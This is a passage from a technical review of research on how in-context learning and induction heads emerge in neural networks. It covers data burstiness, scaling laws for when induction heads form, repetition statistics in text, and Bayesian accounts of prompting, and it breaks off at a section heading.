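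This explains what happens when the exponent is near 1. The network sees the common classes often enough to memorise them early. The rare classes together still make up most of the draws, and in-context learning reduces the loss on all of them at once. Once in-context learning emerges, the network stops memorising, so it never memorises the rare classes. With a much larger exponent, the rare classes contribute too little to the loss to produce in-context learning. With a smaller exponent, the outcome depends on whether there are enough classes to make memorising slow.

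Limited network capacity could also produce a trade-off, but Reddy's experiments are evidence against this. When some training sequences required memory and others contained entirely new classes, a two-layer network learned to solve both kinds. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* likewise finds that the circuits for memorising and generalising can be treated as largely independent.

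The account is less convincing about how training ends. Memorising still reduces the loss as long as some sequences are non-bursty. A network that answers every bursty sequence perfectly from the context, but spreads its probability evenly over 1,600 labels in the other 10%, has an average loss of $0.1 \times \log 1600 \approx 0.74$, which it could reduce by memorising. Reddy's network always ended up with the in-weights solution if the training data contained any non-bursty sequences, unless the data also included new classes. The larger network of Chan and colleagues, however, showed strong in-context learning with 10% non-bursty sequences, at least within 500,000 steps.

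### A reduced model of the induction head

Reddy simplified both the images and the network. Each class $k$ has a random vector $\mu_k$ as its centre, and an item of that class is

$$x = \frac{\mu_k + \varepsilon\eta}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}},$$

where $\eta$ is fresh random noise and $\varepsilon$ sets the variation within the class. There are eight labelled items in each sequence and 32 labels in total, so many classes share a label. The network has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a small classifier. In this setting, Reddy reproduced the effects of burstiness, the number of classes, variation and skew, so none of them depends on handwriting or on a deep transformer.

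In-context accuracy rose slowly at first and then jumped. In the slow phase, the network learned to choose one of the eight labels in the input at random, which raises accuracy from 1/32 to 1/8. At the jump, the first head began to attend to the preceding token and the second to the correct label, as in an induction head.

To test whether this circuit was enough to explain the results, Reddy replaced the two attention layers with a hand-built version that had only three adjustable parameters, which set the strength of attention to the previous token, the strength of the match between query and example, and a general preference for attending to labels. The jump remained when Reddy fixed the preference for labels at zero. The other two parameters also reproduced every effect of the data when combined with the classifier. This is the strongest evidence that burstiness and the other data properties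 affect in-context learning in this task by determining whether an induction head forms.

A still simpler model shows why it forms suddenly. Let $p$ be the strength of attention to the previous token, $m$ the strength of the match, and $r$ the strength with which the classifier turns a copied label into an answer. For $N$ pairs in the input and $L$ labels overall, the loss is

$$\log\!\left(1+(N-1)e^{-z}+(L-N)e^{-z'}\right),$$

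with

$$z=r\,\frac{e^{y}-1}{e^{y}+2N},\qquad z'=r\,\frac{e^{y}}{e^{y}+2N},\qquad y=m\,\frac{e^{p}}{e^{p}+N}.$$

$z$ is the correct label's lead over the other labels in the input, and $z'$ is its lead over labels absent from the input. If all three strengths are zero, the loss is $\log 32 = 3.47$. Raising $r$ alone increases $z'$ but leaves $z$ at zero, so the loss falls towards $\log 8 = 2.08$ as the network spreads its probability evenly over the eight labels in the input. Changing $m$ and $p$ has no effect while $r$ is zero, but the effect grows as $r$ rises. Increasing either $m$ or $p$ also makes the other more beneficial. The long slow phase therefore ends in a sharp drop. The parts of the circuit also multiply one another in the toy model of Singh and colleagues, but Reddy's model adds a simple strategy that gets learning started.

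The model also predicts that in-context learning should be unreliable if there are only eight labels and all of them appear in every sequence. Guessing among the labels in the input then brings no improvement, so $r$ gets no early training signal. When Reddy trained the three-number model on such data, only two of six runs acquired in-context learning, and the other four settled on a worse solution. The full network also failed to learn it reliably.

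Reddy cautions that larger models may use other mechanisms. Many language models also use the same vectors for input and output. In the model's terms, this could make $r$ large from the start, so the slow phase might be unnecessary.

### Learnability and exact copies

Bryan Chan and colleagues model the competition with a formula that mixes a lookup table and a predictor that reads the context. For each input, the best choice is whichever method will have the lower error on new data, and they prove that a simple training procedure can learn to make this choice. For an item seen $n$ times, with $C$ possible labels, the table's excess loss is at most about $\frac{C-1}{2}\cdot\frac{\log n}{n}$. For ten labels, this is roughly 1.0 after 10 sightings and 0.03 after 1,000. The context predictor's error depends on how many irrelevant labels are in the input, so it does not shrink in this way as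 an item becomes familiar. The model should therefore use the context for rare items and the table for common ones. Small transformers trained on five common and five rare classes behaved roughly as predicted, and lost in-context learning sooner on the common classes. With twice as much noise in the inputs, in-context learning did not fade even with about a million training examples. They conclude that the distribution of the data matters because it affects how easily a network can learn each item's label. Their theory leaves out the difficulty of learning the context predictor, which Reddy's model describes.

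That difficulty may be why the recipe fails on more complex images. In *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling*, Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on 90% bursty sequences. The transformers learned in context on Omniglot, but not on two sets of photographs or a set of textures. In-context learning appeared on all three when the training sequences included exact copies of the query image among the examples, whereas the original recipe uses other images of the same class. On Omniglot, a single copy was enough. They argue that finding an identical image is so easy that the network can learn to use a previous-token head without first learning what makes two images similar.

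They conclude that burstiness is not essential. Their result shows that the query's class need not appear three times among the examples. But even one copy makes that class far more common in the sequence than it would be by chance, so the sequence is still bursty in the ordinary sense.

The benefit of exact copies is consistent with the finding that variation within a class helps. The copies used by Bratulić and colleagues are identical only within a sequence. The class still varies from one sequence to the next, so matching becomes easier while memorising stays hard. In Stephanie Chan's experiment with no variation, each class had only one image in the whole training set, which made both matching and memorising easy.

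They also made memorising harder directly by giving the query's class a random label in 20% of sequences and using the same label for the matching examples. In-context learning then appeared even with 200 Omniglot classes, whereas bursty sequences alone did not produce it with 200, 400 or 600. On three new data sets of brain activity recordings, where chance was 33%, burstiness alone gave accuracies of 33–34%. Adding random labels and exact copies raised them to 38%, 40% and 48%, so the method transfers to noisy signals, but only weakly in two of the three cases.

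### Why the data alone do not suffice

Stephanie Chan and colleagues also trained two kinds of recurrent network, a plain one and a long short-term memory network (LSTM). Recurrent networks read a sequence one item at a time and carry forward a running summary, whereas attention gives direct access to any earlier item. The researchers trained all the networks on 1,600 classes with 90% bursty sequences, and matched them to have the same depth and width and about the same number of weights. They tried 15 combinations of training settings for each design at depths of 2 and 12 layers, for a total of 90 runs.

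No recurrent network did better than chance on the in-context test, although transformers succeeded on the same data. A bias toward memorization does not by itself explain this, because the recurrent networks were no better than the transformers on the in-weights test. The result shows that the right data are not enough to produce in-context learning in every network. However, it dates from 2022 and covers only small networks, with one run for each combination of settings, so it does not show that every recurrent design must fail.

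The balance between in-context and in-weights learning also varies among transformers. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares transformers trained on the Omniglot task with only bursty sequences. Some gained layers during training, and others passed the data through the same layers repeatedly. Both designs favoured in-context learning more than an ordinary transformer of the same effective depth did. Repeating layers could weaken in-weights learning, while the networks that grew seemed to keep both abilities.

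### From characters to language

The analogy with language is clearest for unfamiliar names. A name that is rare overall is likely to recur soon after it appears in an article, like a rare character in a bursty sequence. Words with several meanings resemble characters with several labels, since a word usually keeps one meaning within a passage.

The task also differs from language in other ways. Images and labels alternate at fixed positions, and the network predicts only the last label, whereas in text every token is a prediction target and can also help predict later tokens. A repeated character in an Omniglot sequence always has the same label, but a repeated word in text is often followed by something different. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) therefore separates how often a pair of tokens recurs from how reliably the second token follows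 the first, and notes that a bursty Omniglot sequence increases both.

*Eliciting In-Context Learning in Vision-Language Models for Videos* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested the same properties in models that describe short videos. Each bursty context had 16 described clips. Half shared the query's verb and half shared its noun, but none shared both, so the model could not copy a complete answer. For a query that shows someone cutting a carrot, the examples might include cutting an onion and peeling a carrot.

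Models trained on bursty contexts improved steadily as they received more examples, while models trained on randomly chosen contexts improved up to four examples and then levelled off or got worse. Training on only the 100 most common actions clearly weakened in-context learning. Training on the 500 most common weakened it slightly and improved answers when no examples were given. Replacing varied words with standard ones had a smaller effect.

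These experiments bring the data account closer to language, but they don't show how in-context learning first arises. The models included a pretrained language model with fixed weights, so training could build on abilities the language model already had. The test of skew also changed the number of different actions, so it cannot separate the effect of a long tail of rare items from that of greater variety.

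Bryan Chan and colleagues found that memory and context compete in Gemini Nano 1, a language model with 1.8 billion weights. They trained it further on eight questions about where people live, then asked the same questions after stating in the prompt that the person lived in another city. The original model always gave the city in the prompt, but the retrained model sometimes gave the memorised one. This shows that new memories can override the context in a language model, but it doesn't show that burstiness or skew produced the model's in-context learning.

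*Contrast Matters* (2026), a study of language tasks, treats examples as more or less similar to the query rather than as matching or non-matching. It finds that a context also needs contrast among its examples, a condition burstiness does not capture, for a model to learn more than to copy their labels indiscriminately. Stephanie Chan's bursty sequences had some contrast, because a second character appeared as often as the query character, but her experiments did not vary the contrast.

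More skew is not always better. In *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, Azizian and Hasan (2025) find that training distributions with many extreme or unusual cases help a model select the right task when conditions change, but make it generalise less well, especially when data are scarce.

The Omniglot experiments measured only the network's answers, so they do not show how the data properties affect its circuits. Reddy's model explains this for a small network that copies labels, but not for tasks such as producing the opposite of "early", where the answer is not in the input and function vector heads seem to matter more. Even for copying, burstiness could help in more than one way. It gives the network more matches to learn from, and it may also bring them closer together. Muşat and colleagues, who found that longer contexts delay the formation of induction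 heads, suggest that burstiness might work by making the context effectively shorter. If they are right, the distance between repetitions should matter even when their number stays the same.

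## Which repetitions in ordinary text make induction heads form

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Tatsuya Aoyama, Ethan Wilcox and Nathan Schneider examined how often and how reliably word pairs must recur in text for a language model to form induction heads.

Their main model was a small version of GPT-2 with 50 million weights and two layers of eight attention heads each. Each model trained on one billion tokens of English web text in a single pass, and the researchers saved 30 copies of it during training. In every copy, they looked for the head with the highest prefix-matching score, which is the share of attention that goes to the token to be copied. Over training, this score stays flat, then rises steeply and levels off. The researchers fitted three straight lines to the curve and counted the first bend as the point when induction heads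 emerged.

### Batch size, context size and timing

The batch size is the number of sequences a model reads before each weight update, and the context size is the number of tokens in a sequence. Aoyama and colleagues varied the batch size from 4 to 512 with a context of 1,024 tokens, then varied the context from 4 to 2,048 tokens with a batch size of 16. Induction heads emerged after fewer updates when either size was larger. Induction heads did not emerge with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer.

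A longer context also contains more repeated word pairs, so the researchers tested repetition separately. They cut the text into chunks of 64 tokens and set the proportion of chunks that contained at least one repeated pair. A higher proportion made the score rise more steeply and end higher, and at 30% no induction heads formed. The proportion had no statistically clear effect on when the rise began, but the researchers tested only a handful of settings and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

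For the number of updates before emergence, $U$, they fitted the law

$$U = \frac{T}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}},$$

where $B$ is the batch size, $C$ the context size and $T = e^{13.26}$, or about 574,000. Each update reads $B \times C$ tokens, so the number of tokens before emergence is

$$N = U B C = T\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}.$$

With a batch size of 16 and a context of 1,024, the law predicts that induction heads emerge after about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the context to 2,048 lowers the predicted number of updates by 35%, to about 1,820, but raises the number of tokens by 30%, to 60 million. Doubling the batch size instead lowers the number of updates by 23% and raises the number of tokens by 55%.

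The law is based on 35 models. Besides the 50-million-weight models, they include versions with 125 and 350 million weights and six models from Pythia, a public family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. The correlation between predicted and observed token counts was 0.986, but part of this agreement is automatic because both counts contain the factor $BC$. In a harder test, predicting the number of updates for models left out of the fit, the law accounted for 77% to 93% of the variation.

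Model size had no detectable effect on when induction heads formed. When Aoyama and colleagues added it to the equation, its exponent was −0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.13 to 0.125. So a model ten times larger might still form induction heads up to a quarter earlier or a third later. The evidence is also more limited for large models, because all six Pythia models used the same batch size and context size.

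The law probably weakens at long contexts. In runs repeated with three random seeds at a batch size of 16, going from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens reduced the updates needed for induction heads to emerge from about 3,200 to 2,900. That is a drop of about 9%, far less than the predicted 35%. At a batch size of 128, the longest contexts appeared to delay emergence. Earlier emergence also doesn't always mean a lower final loss. With the context fixed at 1,024 tokens, the final loss was lowest at a batch size of 64 and rose with larger batches, although induction heads emerged sooner.

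### Frequency and reliability

Counting chunks with a repeated pair is a crude measure, so Aoyama and colleagues split repetition into two quantities. Frequency is the proportion of tokens that have already occurred in the current context. Reliability is the proportion of those repeated tokens whose next token also followed an earlier occurrence. In the ten-word sequence "morvel tasp quindle dree morvel tasp sorn quindle dree vash", four words are repeats, so frequency is 0.4. The second "morvel" is again followed by "tasp" and the second "quindle" by "dree", but the second "tasp" and the second "dree" are followed by different words than before, so reliability is 0.5.

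An induction head needs both. Frequency determines how often it has an opportunity to copy, and reliability how often copying gives the right answer.

The researchers then generated text in which they could set both frequency and reliability. They counted which tokens follow which in real web text, sampled new 64-token sequences from those counts, and steered the second half of each sequence towards the chosen values. The resulting text has the word-to-word statistics of English but no meaning. They trained 60 models, each on text with a different combination of frequency and reliability.

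The models divided fairly cleanly into those with induction heads and those without. A curve fitted to the scores puts the boundary at

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}.$$

The best head's fitted score is 0.5 everywhere on this curve. Reaching that score requires a reliability of about 0.37 when 10% of tokens are repeats, but only about 0.20 when half are.

Reliability matters more than frequency. Induction heads formed at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, but not at a frequency of 0.3 and a reliability of 0.1, although repeated pairs make up 3% of tokens in both cases. At a reliability of 0.1, heads did not form at any frequency. A model that copied confidently at that reliability would be wrong nine times out of ten, so a copying circuit would do little to improve its predictions.

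The boundary does not carry over directly to real text. In 64-token stretches of the web text, frequency averages 0.17 and reliability 0.07. According to the fitted curve, induction heads need a reliability of about 0.30 at that frequency, yet they did form in models trained on this text with 64-token contexts. One likely reason is that individual words differ widely from these averages. The second half of a person's name dependably follows the first, while almost anything can follow "the". The generated text used the same reliability for all words, and Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether that is a sensible imitation of language.

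Frequency and reliability also differ widely between collections of text. In stretches of 1,024 tokens, the web text has a frequency of 0.46 and a reliability of 0.14. The Pile, a mixed collection often used to train research models, has a frequency of 0.67 and a reliability of 0.54. Splitting words into smaller tokens also creates more repeated pairs.

### Where the shape of the word distribution matters

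A third experiment dropped the English statistics altogether. Aoyama and colleagues built artificial languages in which they controlled three further properties:

- whether the next token depends on the current one at all;
- whether tokens fall into categories, so that members of a category tend to have similar successors, much as nouns do;
- whether the overall frequencies of tokens are uniform, bell-shaped or Zipfian.

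Below the boundary, with the frequency and reliability of repetition both at 0.1, models trained on these languages never formed induction heads. Well above it, with both at 0.9, models formed them on every language in which tokens depend on their predecessors, whatever its categories or word frequencies. Near the boundary, at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, models formed them on only one language, which was Zipfian and had both categories and dependence between neighbouring tokens.

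This pattern makes sense if repetition is the main reason models learn to copy. Copying then helps enough to be learned in any language when repeated pairs are common and reliable, but not when they are rare. In between, a small additional advantage can determine whether a model learns to copy. The experiment does not show what that advantage is, or whether skew would be enough without categories.

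The results for languages without dependence between neighbouring tokens are harder to interpret. The best heads in models trained on these languages had low prefix-matching scores even with both settings at 0.9, but other measures showed copying. The models raised the probability of the correct token on repeated random sequences, perhaps by a mechanism that the prefix-matching score does not detect.

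Skew had a different role in the character experiments, where a moderate amount let networks memorise the common characters without losing in-context learning. Once a network had memorised a character's label, it no longer needed the examples. In the artificial languages, however, a token has many possible successors, so even a model that has learned all their probabilities can still predict better by copying the successor that appeared earlier in the sequence.

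The label of a repeated character was also completely reliable. Bursty character sequences probably lie well inside the boundary of the region where induction heads form regardless of the distribution. The two findings about skew are therefore compatible, since one concerns whether the circuit forms when the incentive is marginal and the other concerns whether a network keeps using context when it could memorise.

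### How repetition shortens the plateau

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, explain why repetition speeds up learning in a model simple enough to analyse. The network receives $n$ random vectors, each with $d$ numbers, and must transform one of them in a fixed way while ignoring the others. It has to learn both where to attend and which transformation to apply. Let $w$ measure its progress on the transformation, and let $a$ be the lead of the relevant vector's attention score over the others. Both start at zero, and early in training they grow at the rates

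$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{1+a}{n\sqrt d}, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = \frac{w}{n\sqrt d}.$$

Each part helps the other grow, as in the toy models of Singh and colleagues and of Reddy, so a plateau ends in an abrupt drop. Both rates are divided by $n\sqrt d$, so doubling the sequence length roughly doubles the length of the plateau, apart from a logarithmic factor.

If the relevant vector appears $r$ times, a network that spreads its attention evenly already gives that vector $r/n$ of its attention instead of $1/n$. The length of the plateau is then proportional to $n\sqrt d/r$. In a two-layer transformer trained on a more realistic version of the task, doubling the repetition shortened the plateau by about 43%, somewhat less than the 50% this formula predicts.

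Zucchet and colleagues also tested a task that needs an induction head. The network reads a list of token pairs, then one token from the list, and must give that token's partner. Repeating the queried token within the list made learning up to four times faster, and querying a few tokens more often across the whole training set made it up to twice as fast. These gains also appeared on test lists without any repetition.

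Too much repetition did harm because, when the queried token occurs several times with the same partner, the network can output the most common partner in the list. This strategy fails on a list without repeats.

Doubling the number of pairs in the list made learning take almost five times as long. This seems to contradict the law from web text, in which language models form induction heads after fewer updates when the context is longer. But each list contained a single question, so a longer list added only distractors. A longer stretch of ordinary text also adds repeated pairs and gives the model more predictions to learn from at each update. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that these benefits level off while the search keeps getting harder, which could explain the weak gains and possible delays at their longest contexts.

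Findings on repetition differ in a similar way. In web text, repetition changed how steep the rise was but did not clearly change when it began. Zucchet and colleagues counted the task as learned once accuracy reached 5%. A steeper rise reaches that level sooner even if it begins at the same time, so the disagreement may come partly from how learning was measured.

If repetition makes induction heads form by rewarding copying, a model that can copy by other means should form fewer of them on the same text. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports that models with a separate copying mechanism had 4 induction heads in a test on 128-token sequences, compared with 13–15 in ordinary models.

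*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, a 2026 paper on a more efficient variant of attention, found that training models on copying instead of ordinary text improved retrieval but made them worse at language. It therefore describes a milder method that repeats some sentences later in otherwise normal text.

### Parallel phrases and few-shot tasks

The law and the boundary concern the formation of a copying circuit. A model trained on text with enough repeated pairs may still do poorly on few-shot tasks that copying cannot solve. Function vector heads seem to matter more for those tasks.

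In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) looked for a looser kind of repetition that might make induction heads form. They call two phrases in the same passage parallel if both follow the same template. In one of their examples, a medical text, "mortality rates again in 2015" precedes "Infant mortality in 2013". The final words differ, but a reader who has seen the first phrase can guess that the second will end in a year.

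To find parallel phrases automatically, they trained a small GPT-2 model for one step on earlier phrases in a passage and checked whether this improved its prediction of a later one. If $w$ stands for the original weights and $w'$ for the weights after that step, the strength of the parallel is

$$\log p(x \mid c;\, w') - \log p(x \mid c;\, w),$$

where $x$ is the last token of the later phrase and $c$ the words before it. The phrases in the pairs they found were on average 343 tokens apart.

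They then replaced the last token of the later phrase with a random one in the strongest 5–20% of cases, and continued training GPT-2 models of four sizes on the altered text. As a control, they replaced the same number of tokens at random positions. They tested the models on nine simple tasks, including changing the tense of verbs and recognising synonyms, with 64 to 128 examples in the prompt.

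| Damage to the training text | Average relative loss of few-shot accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random tokens | 1.5% |
| Tokens that depend on distant text, parallel phrases spared | 17.5% |
| Parallel phrases, exact repeated pairs spared | 37.9% |
| All parallel phrases | 51.1% |

The 37.9% loss shows that parallels other than exact repetition matter. Even accuracy at copying the input fell by 81.8% in that condition, although the repeated pairs were still intact. After ordinary training on 128 examples of each task, the models did about as well as the control models, so they had not simply become worse at the tasks.

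The experiment is less informative about how the ability first arises, because Chen and colleagues started from models that could already learn from context. Random endings also teach the model that earlier phrases are a bad guide to later ones, in addition to removing useful lessons. A model trained from scratch on text with few parallels might behave differently.

Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, instead added related material to each context by grouping documents with similar wording. Training software usually fills each context with unrelated documents placed end to end. They trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 150 billion tokens. Grouping similar documents raised few-shot accuracy on seven text-classification tests by 11.6%, in relative terms, over random grouping. However, models whose attention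 was blocked across document boundaries did about as well as the models trained on similar documents with contexts of 2,048 tokens, and better with 8,192. Much of the gain may therefore come from removing distracting text, and similar documents may contribute little as examples.

The HAPAX experiment removes the reward for copying repeated pairs but leaves the text intact, which avoids teaching the model false patterns. According to *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, 31.7% of the tokens in the training data completed a pair that had already occurred in the context. Ignoring the loss on those tokens reduced accuracy at copying random sequences by 66%. Ignoring the loss on the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect on copying in a comparison made early in training.

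On 34 tasks that call for a new answer, the HAPAX model scored 19.5% and an ordinary model scored 20.6%. Some of the ordinary model's successes came from copying an answer that appeared among the examples. When the researchers chose examples that never contained the right answer, the ordinary model's score dropped to 15.1%, while the HAPAX model scored 22.1%.

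## In-context learning as Bayesian inference about a hidden topic

A document usually keeps to one subject and one way of writing about it, and repeated word pairs and parallel phrases both reflect this consistency. Building on this, Xie and colleagues propose that a model infers the task behind a prompt's examples as it would infer a document's topic.

In one of the paper's examples, the prompt has three lines: "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". Short biographies often state a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, so a model trained on many of them would probably learn this pattern. The examples in the prompt indicate which part of the pattern to use.

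### A hidden concept behind each document

Xie and colleagues assume that every training document has a hidden concept $\theta$, drawn from a prior $p(\theta)$. A hidden Markov model then generates the document's tokens by moving randomly through unseen states and emitting a token at each step. In a biography, a state could combine a person with a property such as name or nationality. The person rarely changes while the property often does, and the concept determines which property tends to follow which. The network is trained only on the tokens, but it can lower its training loss by inferring the concept from earlier sentences.

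If the network has learned the distribution of documents exactly, its probability for an answer $y$ is the posterior predictive:

$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\theta} p(y \mid \theta, \text{prompt})\; p(\theta \mid \text{prompt}).$$

The factor $p(y \mid \theta, \text{prompt})$ is the probability of the answer if $\theta$ is the right concept. The factor $p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})$ is the posterior probability of that concept. It is proportional to the prior $p(\theta)$ times $p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta)$, the probability that the concept would produce this prompt. The sum becomes an integral if the concepts form a continuous range.

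Suppose there are only two concepts, equally likely at the start. Under concept A, a nationality follows a name, and each pair in the prompt has probability 0.8. Under concept B, an occupation is just as likely to follow, and each pair has probability 0.4. Every pair then doubles the odds in favour of A, so three pairs make them 8 to 1, which is a posterior probability of 8/9. If "Polish" also has probability 0.8 under A and 0.4 under B, the model's prediction is

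$$\tfrac{8}{9}\times 0.8 + \tfrac{1}{9}\times 0.4 \approx 0.76.$$

Without any examples it would be 0.6. After ten examples the odds are 1,024 to 1 and the prediction is just under 0.8.

### When the inference succeeds

A prompt contains transitions that are unusual in ordinary documents. Biographies go from a nationality to an occupation, for example, but in the prompt "German" is followed by "Mahatma Gandhi". Such jumps are improbable under every concept, and they may happen to be less improbable under a wrong concept than under the right one. Standard theorems about Bayesian inference do not cover this case, because they usually require the data to be independent or to come from the distribution the model assumes.

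Xie and colleagues prove that the inference can still succeed. Besides a network that fits the training distribution exactly, their theorem requires that:

- the prompt's concept is one of the training concepts;
- a delimiter, such as a line break, separates the examples, and no concept makes it much more likely than another does;
- each example starts roughly as text after a delimiter would start in a training document;
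- the right concept rules out no transition between hidden states, so the prompt is never impossible under it.

The last requirement, distinguishability, is that the examples contain enough evidence to outweigh the jumps between them. For an example of $k$ tokens, it is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) > \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

for every wrong concept $\theta$. Here $\theta^*$ is the right concept, and $\mathrm{KL}_j$ measures how much better, on average, it predicts the $j$th token than $\theta$ does. The terms on the right limit how far the start of an example and the delimiter can mislead.

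In the two-concept example, each pair favours A by a factor of 2. If the jump between examples can favour B by at most a factor of 1.5, the odds for A grow by at least a third with every example, but they may shrink if the jump can favour B by a factor of 3.

When the condition holds, the posterior probability of every wrong concept falls exponentially with the number of examples. In the limit, only the right concept contributes to the sum, so the model's most likely answer is the best possible one for the task and only unavoidable error remains. The theorem does not give the number of examples a real model needs.

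If the condition fails for some concept, that concept must closely resemble the right one, so confusing the two adds limited error. Under further assumptions, Xie and colleagues show that the bound on the extra error falls roughly as $1/k$, so longer examples help even if the additional text is all in the inputs. They checked this with GPT-3 on short passages from LAMBADA. Accuracy was 69.8% with five short examples, 69.6% with each short example shown twice, and 70.7% with five longer examples. The gain from longer examples is small but in the predicted direction, even though they resembled the test passages less.

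### The GINC experiments

To test the theory on trained networks, Xie and colleagues created a synthetic data set called GINC. It has five equally likely concepts and 1,000 training documents totaling about 10 million tokens. The test prompts contained up to 64 examples of 3 to 10 tokens each, and the network had to supply the last token of a new example.

Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples. With 64 examples of 10 tokens, the averages over five training runs were:

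| Network | Weights | 50-token vocabulary | 100-token vocabulary | 150-token vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 29 million | 60.2% | 67.4% | 92.8% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 85 million | 81.2% | 84.6% | 98.4% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 115 million | 84.7% | 88.7% | 98.1% |
| LSTM | 28 million | 95.8% | 95.8% | 99.2% |

A larger vocabulary makes the task easier because each token then reveals more about the hidden state.

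The LSTMs did better than every transformer, although they had the fewest weights. Xie and colleagues suggest that an LSTM's running summary suits data from a hidden Markov model. But in the handwritten-character experiments, no recurrent network did better than chance on new characters. A running summary may be enough to recognise one of five familiar concepts, as GINC requires, but not to connect a new image with a label assigned only in the current sequence.

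Three changes made in-context learning fail in a four-layer transformer. When all the training documents came from a single concept, adding examples to the prompt did not improve accuracy. In-context learning also failed when the network was trained on random transitions, even though it then saw every possible pair of neighbouring tokens. Finally, when the prompts came from five new concepts, the network trained on the original data could not learn them from the examples. A Bayesian predictor whose prior covers only the training concepts would be expected to fail this last test too, though in other settings networks behave as if they had a broader prior.

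GINC also reproduced some oddities of GPT-3. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, and in one version of the data, prompts with no examples did better than prompts with a few. Xie and colleagues think that when there are only a few examples, the prompt's unfamiliar format hurts accuracy more than the examples help.

The theory assumes that the network fits the pretraining distribution perfectly, so it cannot explain the effects of size or architecture. With the 50-token vocabulary, the 12-layer and 16-layer transformers had the same loss of 1.33 on held-out documents, but their in-context accuracies were 81% and 85%. The LSTM had a slightly worse loss of 1.35, but its accuracy was 96%. Networks that predict ordinary documents about equally well can therefore differ on prompts, which make up a tiny and unusual part of the distribution.

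### What "Bayesian" can mean

Someone who calls in-context learning Bayesian may be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence: that a network's outputs match those of a Bayesian predictor, that the network represents a posterior internally, or that Bayesian inference explains why training produced the ability.

To check the outputs, a researcher needs data for which the prior and the probabilities under each hypothesis are known, so that the correct prediction can be calculated. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) uses a standard identity to measure the mismatch. For squared error,

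$$\text{error} = \text{Bayes gap} + \text{posterior variance}.$$

The Bayes gap is the distance between the network's predictions and the optimal ones. The posterior variance is the remaining uncertainty about the task. It depends on the examples and would be the same for any network. A small Bayes gap is most informative when plausible non-Bayesian methods would have a large one.

A network can match the predictions of Bayesian inference without representing a posterior. With two urns containing 80% and 20% red balls, the correct prediction depends only on how many more red balls than blue have appeared, so a network could count the balls and look up the answer in a stored table. To show that a network represents a posterior, researchers would have to find a quantity inside it that follows the posterior as examples accumulate, and then show that changing this quantity alters the predictions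 as Bayes' rule implies.

Training experiments are needed to test whether in-context learning arises because training rewards inferring a hidden concept. If it does, the ability should disappear when there is no concept to infer, and it did in small-scale experiments with the single-concept version of GINC. However, part of the claim is true by definition. The training loss is lowest when a network predicts the true conditional probabilities, which for documents with hidden concepts are given by the posterior predictive distribution. This explains why Bayesian predictions minimize the loss, but not why or when gradient descent finds them. Later work tries to explain this by treating training itself as a kind of Bayesian inference.

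These claims are not about the probabilities a model states when asked. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) examined those stated probabilities and found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when updating them. Models that could reason at length and run code did much better, and came close even to posteriors that have no exact formula. But a model can do this by writing out a calculation, so its success is weak evidence of how it predicts a single token from examples.

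### Random labels

If a model infers the task from the examples, wrong labels should mislead it. Min, Lyu and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), using six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters and 26 classification and multiple-choice data sets. The prompts normally contained 16 examples. Replacing the correct labels with random ones usually lowered performance by no more than 5 percentage points. The average loss was 2.6 points for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice.

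Other parts of the examples mattered more. In several of the models tested further, replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered performance by 3–16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5–16 points when the model predicted the label directly from the input. Leaving out either the inputs or the labels removed most of the benefit of the examples. Min and colleagues conclude that the models may have relied on what they learned in training instead of the pairing of inputs and labels. Examples would then help a model find a task it has already learned rather than teach it a new one.

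This conclusion fits the theory of Xie and colleagues better than it first appears to, because the theory treats inputs and format, as well as labels, as evidence about the concept. Suppose the concept "sentiment of film reviews" makes each input twice as likely as a rival concept does. The sentiment concept gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1, while the rival gives each label 0.5. An example with a correct label then multiplies the odds for the sentiment concept by $2 \times 0.9/0.5 = 3.6$, and one with a wrong label multiplies them by 0.4. If half the labels are wrong, the odds still rise by a factor of 1.44 for every two examples.

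With these numbers, a prompt in which every label is wrong should make the model abandon the right concept. Min and colleagues tested this with two models. In three of four comparisons, the models kept 92–100% of the improvement from examples. In the fourth, performance fell by nearly 10 points but stayed above the level without examples. A defender of the Bayesian account could assume that the inputs favour the sentiment concept more strongly. If they favour it by a factor of 6, even an example with a wrong label raises the odds of that concept. The account can accommodate the result this way only because nobody has measured these probabilities in a real model.

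The finding about labels also has limits. The tests used established benchmarks, so the models probably knew the tasks or similar ones. Min and colleagues point out that the loss reached nearly 14 points for one model on a set of financial sentences, and that synthetic tasks may depend more on correct labels. They also note that Kim and colleagues later found a substantial drop in classification performance when they reversed the labels. A task with invented labels would be a stricter test, because the model could not recover the pairing from memory.

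### The martingale test

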